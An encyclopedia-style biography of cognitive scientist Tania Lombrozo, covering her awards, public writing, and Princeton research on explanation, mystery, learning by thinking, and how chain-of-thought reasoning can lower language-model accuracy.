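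According to her CV, Lombrozo joined the executive committee of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology in 2006, co-chaired the program of its 2009 meeting with Tony Chemero, and served a second term on the committee from 2012 to 2015. She was the society's president from 2019 to 2021 and gave her presidential address, "Ideal Believers," online in July 2021. She also served on the board of directors of the Association for Psychological Science from 2021 to 2024.

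### Awards

The society had given Lombrozo its William James Prize in 2004, while she was a graduate student, for a paper on teleological explanation. Most of her later awards came between 2009 and 2016.

| Year | Award | Giver | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | William James Prize | Society for Philosophy and Psychology | Best essay by a psychology graduate student at the annual meeting |
| 2009 | Mary C. Potter Award | Women in Cognitive Science | Creativity, experimental rigor and a focus on basic questions in a junior scientist's work |
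| 2010 | Stanton Award | Society for Philosophy and Psychology | A young scholar's contributions to interdisciplinary research |
| 2011 | CAREER Award | National Science Foundation | Grant of $551,037 to study the role of explanation in cognition |
| 2011 | Scholar Award in Understanding Human Cognition | James S. McDonnell Foundation | Grant of $600,000 to study how thinking leads to learning |
| 2012 | Janet Taylor Spence Award | Association for Psychological Science | Creative and innovative work by promising scientists |
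| 2014 | Early Investigator Award | Society of Experimental Psychologists | Significant early contributions to experimental psychology |
| 2014 | Outstanding Early Career Award | Psychonomic Society | Significant early contributions to scientific psychology |
| 2016 | Distinguished Scientific Award for Early Career Contributions | American Psychological Association | Contributions in the first nine years after the doctorate |
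| 2020 | Joseph B. Gittler Award | American Psychological Foundation | Contributions to the philosophical foundations of psychological knowledge |

The two grants supported long projects. The CAREER funding ran from April 2011 to March 2018, and the McDonnell funding from 2012 to 2020.

Some of the prizes are more selective than others. The Society of Experimental Psychologists' *Early Investigator Award* usually goes to one person a year. Joshua Tenenbaum, another member of Lombrozo's dissertation committee, won it before she did. Lombrozo was one of six winners of the Spence Award in 2012, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *APS Janet Taylor Spence Award for Transformative Early Career Contributions*. The Psychonomic Society also gives several awards each year, according to Princeton University's *Prof. Lombrozo Selected for 2014 Outstanding Early Career Award*. The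 American Psychological Association gives its awards in ten areas of psychology, according to Harvard University's *Katie A. McLaughlin, Lab Director, wins the Distinguished Scientific Award* (2016).

Of Lombrozo's awards, the Gittler Award best fits her position between psychology and philosophy. Earlier winners include the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Daniel Kahneman, according to the University of Waterloo's *Igor Grossmann receives Joseph B. Gittler Award* (2019). The Gittler is the latest individual prize on her March 2024 CV, and a more recent speaker biography, TEDxNewEngland's *Tania Lombrozo*, lists no later one.

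None of these ten awards came from an organization of philosophers alone, but philosophy departments, including those at Duke and the CUNY Graduate Center, have invited her to speak. She has also published in philosophy journals such as *Philosophical Studies* and *Philosophers' Imprint*. In 2017 she held a fellowship from the American Council of Learned Societies, which supports research in the humanities and related social sciences.

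### Writing for the public

Lombrozo started a *Psychology Today* blog in January 2012 and wrote 14 posts for it by March 2013. She called it "Explananda," the philosophers' term for things that need explaining. In October 2012 she also began writing for "13.7: Cosmos & Culture," a blog run by the American public radio network NPR. She wrote weekly until April 2018 and produced more than 200 posts. NPR's *Tania Lombrozo* described her as a researcher on the drive to explain, causal and moral reasoning, and learning.

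She had been interested in evolution as a public question since graduate school. In 2006 she published an article with Andrew Shtulman and Michael Weisberg on what psychology and education research could contribute to the controversy over intelligent design. From 2006 to 2011 she advised "Understanding Science," an education project at Berkeley's Museum of Paleontology.

Sentientism, a campaign website, quotes Lombrozo as saying that new research can't promise a scientific account of human origins with the psychological appeal of creationism. She thinks it can still shed light on why some people find a worldview without supernatural causes beautiful and fulfilling. "There is something deeply satisfying in broadening the scope of what we understand," she said. Her concession about creationism fits her research with Alzheimer's patients. If people prefer explanations that cite a purpose throughout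 life, evidence alone may not remove the advantage of an account of human origins that supplies one.

She has also written and spoken about women in academic life. In her 2012 interview she said that women were still seriously underrepresented in philosophy, and that this made her especially pleased to win an award named for Janet Taylor Spence, a pioneering researcher on gender. By then she was serving on the Women in Philosophy Task Force and on the diversity committee of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology. In 2014 she published "Women, power, and prestige" in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*.

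Between 2012 and 2019, Lombrozo contributed short essays to six collections edited by the literary agent John Brockman, including one on machines that think. After she stopped writing for NPR, she published three essays in the science magazine *Nautilus*. The first, in 2019, was "Human exceptionalism stifles progress." The second, in 2021, was about existential comfort without God, and the third, in 2023, was about supernatural explanations.

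## Princeton: belief, curiosity and artificial minds

Lombrozo moved to Princeton in 2018 as a professor of psychology, with further appointments in philosophy and at the University Center for Human Values. She became the Arthur W. Marks '19 Professor in 2020, according to her CV, though Wikipedia gives 2019. She has directed the university's Program in Cognitive Science since 2021.

At Princeton, her lab added belief and curiosity to its research on explanation. Emily Liquin, her co-author on the "picky with a purpose" hypothesis, studied what makes people curious and which explanations satisfy them. Kerem Oktar studied why people keep their beliefs when much of society disagrees, and won the Cognitive Science Society's 2022 Marr Prize for the best student paper at its annual meeting. Corey Cusimano worked on whether people think moral reasons can justify a belief, Casey Lewry on ideas of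 moral progress, Telli Davoodi on religious and scientific explanations, and David Kinney on how people simplify causal models. Thalia Vrantsidis continued the research on simplicity.

### Mystery in science and religion

In 2018 the John Templeton Foundation gave Lombrozo $549,864 to study when people want an explanation and when they will accept a mystery. In *Science Demands Explanation, Religion Tolerates Mystery*, Liquin, Metz and Lombrozo (2020) compared scientific questions, such as why the earth goes around the sun, with religious ones, such as why there is a God. Participants judged that the scientific questions needed an explanation more, and they were less willing to accept "it's a mystery" as an answer to those questions. Both religious believers and nonbelievers made this distinction.

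The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for confidence in one study and, in another, compared claims that each participant held with equal confidence. They checked this because people are on average surer of their scientific beliefs than of their religious ones, and someone who doubts that God exists has little reason to ask why. The difference was related to whether participants thought that humans could understand the answer, that the same answer was true for everyone, and that people ought to look for it. These are correlations, so people may tolerate a mystery because they think the answer is beyond human understanding, or they may say it is beyond understanding because they are content with the mystery.

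Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo later found that how people hold a belief does not depend only on its subject. Beliefs that go against the scientific consensus on topics like vaccination and climate change often had the properties of religious beliefs, while the belief that there is no God looked more like a belief about science. *Varieties of Ignorance* (2022), by Davoodi and Lombrozo, reports that people who call something "unknown" come across as caring more about knowledge than people who call it a "mystery."

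### Learning without new observations

The people who explained the robots at Berkeley learned more than others who saw the same robots. Lombrozo calls this learning by thinking, or gaining new knowledge without new observations. She gave a talk on it for the online magazine Edge in 2017, and her long-running McDonnell grant was titled "Knowledge from nowhere." The title expresses a paradox. If a mind already contains everything a conclusion requires, there seems to be nothing left to learn, and if something is missing, thinking can't supply it.

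In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), Lombrozo described four kinds of learning by thinking and matched each with something AI systems do.

| Kind | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Trying to explain how a zipper works shows people that they understand it less well than they thought | Agents that learn to predict explanations along with solutions rely less on easy but misleading features |
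| Simulation | Picturing three gears in a row shows which way the last one turns | A program uses a model of its surroundings to generate practice data |
| Analogy | Darwin used selective breeding to think about natural selection | A language model writes and solves a few related problems before the one it has to answer |
| Reasoning | A driver combines "today is Wednesday" with "avoid this parking lot on Wednesdays" | A language model gets more word problems right when it writes out the steps |

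All four can expose a mistake as well as produce a new idea. In one study of reasoning, researchers showed people their own earlier arguments, disguised as someone else's. Participants rejected the invalid ones about two thirds of the time.

### Is it really learning?

A skeptic could say that thinking only makes explicit what a person already knew. The philosopher John Norton holds a similar view of thought experiments, which he regards as ordinary arguments in picturesque form. In *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life* (2019), Lombrozo compared thought experiments with everyday learning by thinking. The chapter appeared in a book edited by Arnon Levy and Peter Godfrey-Smith, her Stanford supervisor.

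She agrees with Norton that one can write out any episode of learning by thinking as an argument. Her example is an experiment in which five-year-olds saw two sick carrots from an illustrated garden. Both had grown in red soil, which could explain why they were sick, but the shade of a tree could also explain one and a broken sprinkler the other. Children who were asked to explain why the plants were sick were more likely to draw later conclusions that fit the single cause. They reasoned as if they had added a premise that simpler explanations are more likely.

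But Lombrozo denies that people could have reached the same conclusions by arguing. Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black asked people to imagine a narrow cup and a wide one of the same height, filled to the same level, and to say which they would have to tilt farther before the water poured out. Only 18.8 percent correctly chose the narrow cup. When participants closed their eyes and tilted the cups, imagining water in them, all of them tilted the narrow cup farther. They remembered something about pouring that distinguished the two cups, but they could not use it to answer a question in words.

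People who tilt a real cup can feel how far their hands have moved, so they aren't relying on thought alone. A further experiment provides better evidence because participants only visualized the motion. They again did better than people who gave a verbal judgment.

In the 2024 review, Lombrozo explains such cases by how the mind represents information. The Roman numeral XLVIII and the Arabic numeral 48 stand for the same number, but it is much easier to see that the number is even from the Arabic form, and the usual methods of arithmetic work only on that form. Thinking can likewise turn information that only one mental process can use into a form that other processes can use. The person can then act on information they already had, reason from it and tell someone else about it.

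This answer works well for the cups. Four out of five people were wrong about which cup to tilt farther, so it would be odd to insist that they already knew. The parking example is closer to what the skeptic has in mind, but even there the driver had not put the two facts together and might have parked in the wrong place.

Explanation is a harder case. When people in the experiments on root causes had to justify their choices, they never mentioned their preference for fewer unexplained causes. Their thinking therefore didn't make a *known* premise explicit, because nobody had established that the preference was correct. This meets the skeptic's objection, but it also raises doubt about whether the result counts as knowledge. Lombrozo replies that evolution and experience have probably shaped these preferences to fit the world at least roughly. She acknowledges in the chapter that she hasn't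 shown that learning by thinking is even likely to have good effects. In the Berkeley experiment with misleading vehicles, explaining had bad effects.

She also argues that explaining can help even when the explanation is false. She cites a study of the self-explanation effect by Michelene Chi and colleagues, in which eighth graders benefited from explaining a text about the circulatory system even though many of their explanations were wrong. Chi's group suggested that stating a mistaken idea made it easier to notice that it conflicted with the text. But the students had the text in front of them, so the correction came partly from the text. The experiment shows that explaining helps people use evidence, but not that thinking alone corrects mistakes.

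In Lombrozo's account, minds need to do this because they have limited time and memory. They can't work out every consequence of a fact when they first learn it, and they don't know which consequences they will need, so they work out most of them only when a question comes up. She calls this learning "on demand." An AI system with fewer limits than a person, or with a very narrow job, should therefore depend on it less.

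### What a language model gains by thinking

Lombrozo opens the 2024 review with an example from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When asked whether 420 is 60 percent of 700, the model first answered no. It then multiplied 700 by 0.6, got 420 and corrected its answer without outside feedback.

Ben Prystawski and colleagues propose an explanation for why such steps help. A model's training data may include many texts that connect A with B and many that connect B with C, but few that connect A with C. Two short inferences are then more reliable than one long one. Lombrozo sees a parallel with people, who also do better when they first produce something intermediate that leads to the answer. But she calls the language model a distinctly "unhuman" kind of mind and leaves open whether it only imitates reasoning. According to the press release *Like humans, AI could learn simply by thinking*, carried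 by Scimex, this is one of the questions she plans to pursue.

The word "learning" also fits the models less well. Writing out the steps doesn't change a model's internal settings, so the model can use what it has worked out only while that text is part of its input. The parallel is closer when developers train a model on its own successful reasoning, a case Lombrozo also mentions.

### When reasoning made models worse

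If explaining can mislead people, a model might be misled on the same tasks by writing out its reasoning. Lombrozo tested this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) with four other researchers and Thomas Griffiths, who had taught with her at Berkeley and is now also at Princeton. They chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. They gave these tasks to leading models of the time, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before answering.

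Models performed much worse with reasoning on three of the tasks. In the first, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. In the second, it had to pick the face it had just seen from a set of five similar faces. The third was the Berkeley task in which two of ten vehicles break the general rule, but with license plates instead of unique colors. The table gives results without and then with reasoning. Guessing would score 50 percent on the strings and 20 percent on the faces.

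| Model | Letter strings correct | Faces correct | Rounds needed to learn the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | not tested |

The largest loss that Liu and colleagues report is 36.3 percentage points, on the letter strings. It comes from comparing o1-preview, an OpenAI model that always reasoned before answering, with GPT-4o answering directly. Those are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points when it reasoned first is better evidence of the effect of reasoning.

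The vehicle results look most like the human ones. The models had every earlier answer in their input and could have looked up each license plate. With reasoning, GPT-4o stopped improving at about eight correct answers out of ten, the score the general rule alone would give. When the researchers told the model to match license plates, it did as well with reasoning as without. So it could do the task, but its reasoning led it toward the rule. The procedure differed slightly from the Berkeley one, since the models reasoned before each guess, while people explained each answer after seeing whether they were right.

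On the other three tasks, reasoning hurts people but did not consistently hurt the models. When the models judged whether two statements contradicted each other, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53 to 94 percent on one set of problems but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73 to 68 percent. Reasoning made no reliable difference on a version of the tilted cups task, and it mostly helped the models choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features. Liu and colleagues point out that models are trained on a great deal of logic, have no experience of pouring water, and can access the whole list of features at once. They concede that adapting the tasks for machines may also have removed the effect.

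Human failures were therefore a useful but imperfect guide to where models would fail. To test its usefulness, the researchers compared their 50 results with 378 from an earlier survey of chain-of-thought prompting. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the survey, and none had as large an average drop in performance as their own results.

These models are long out of date, and their successors commonly reason before answering. Researchers now study how much reasoning is best. According to a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes one explanation from Wu and colleagues, that each step can introduce an error and the errors add up. Wu's group also found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. Models can also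 give up on a line of thought too soon. Wang and colleagues found that wrong answers on hard problems came with 418 percent more switches between lines of thought, so a long answer can consist of many abandoned attempts.

Whether extra thinking helps still depends on the type of question. On *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, it helped models work out what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers tasks about what other people believe or want. Models failed more often on these tasks when they reasoned for longer. That could just mean that hard questions take longer, but capping the length of the reasoning helped. Some failures arose because models started from the answer options and worked backward to justify one. These results support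 the 2024 paper's general warning that extra thinking can hurt, but they don't test its proposal that human psychology can predict when it will.

### Natural and Artificial Minds

On September 26, 2024, Lombrozo and the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie launched Natural and Artificial Minds, a research initiative within Princeton's AI laboratory. Their *Invitation* to the launch event described the aim as rethinking theory-driven cognitive science in the age of AI. The speakers were Jay McClelland, a pioneer of neural-network models of the mind, and Alison Gopnik, Lombrozo's former colleague at Berkeley.

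The Templeton World Charity Foundation is funding a related research hub with a $799,999 grant from September 2025 to August 2027. Griffiths directs the hub, and Lombrozo and Leslie are co-directors. The foundation's *Natural and Artificial Minds* lists three lines of research: why people learn from so much less than AI systems need, how to adapt psychological methods to evaluate AI, and what kinds of understanding there are.

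Lombrozo's main AI paper of 2026 is *Machine understanding*. She supervised the project, and Huili Chen led the writing. Chen, Grimm and colleagues ask which of two imaginary programs better understands falling objects. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of real measurements and scores 83 percent on a test. The other computes it from the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and scores 76 percent.

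If understanding means performing well, the table does better on this test, though it will fail for any time it doesn't list. The formula does better if understanding means having the right internal model, because it represents how distance depends on time. Some philosophers would also require a certain history, such as contact with real falling objects through the training data. Others would require conscious experience, though that seems more relevant to understanding an emotion such as grief than to understanding gravity.

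Chen and colleagues remain neutral among these accounts. They want people who say that a machine understands something to specify the machine, the subject and the sense of "understands," and then to check that their evidence fits the claim. A high score on the bar exam may be good evidence that a law student understands the law but poor evidence that a language model does, because the model can pass without the abilities the exam is meant to detect. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) uses the framework to show how a language model can have understanding in the sense of an ability but not in the sense of an internal model.

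The paper also bears on AI safety. Chen and colleagues warn that people often discover what a system fails to understand only after it has caused harm, for example in medicine or law. They recommend examining a system's training data and internal workings as well as its test scores. They also suggest that whether an AI therapist is acceptable could depend on what the people concerned think it understands. Their framework can reveal that two sides mean different things by "understanding", but it doesn't determine which meaning a regulator should adopt. They list which account best serves safety as an unresolved question.

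### Essays and a book

Lombrozo had argued against narrow definitions of thinking a decade earlier, in an Edge essay called *Don't Be A Chauvinist About Thinking*. She summarized the essay in *Is There Something Uncanny About Machines That Can Think?* (Lombrozo, 2015), writing that we should resist limiting the word to "thinking like adult humans" or "thinking like contemporary computers." She also suggested that thinking machines make people uneasy in an existential way, perhaps because "we're threatened by the idea that human thinking isn't unique."

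Lombrozo showed a similar impatience with treating people as a special case in the title of her 2019 *Nautilus* essay, "Human exceptionalism stifles progress." In a 2023 *Nautilus* essay on why people "hallucinate" supernatural explanations, she reversed the comparison and likened people to machines. Its subtitle reads, "We're not so different from an error-prone chatbot." Her book *Why We Ask Why* came out in October 2026, the same month as the *Choiceology* interview in which she discussed simplicity.
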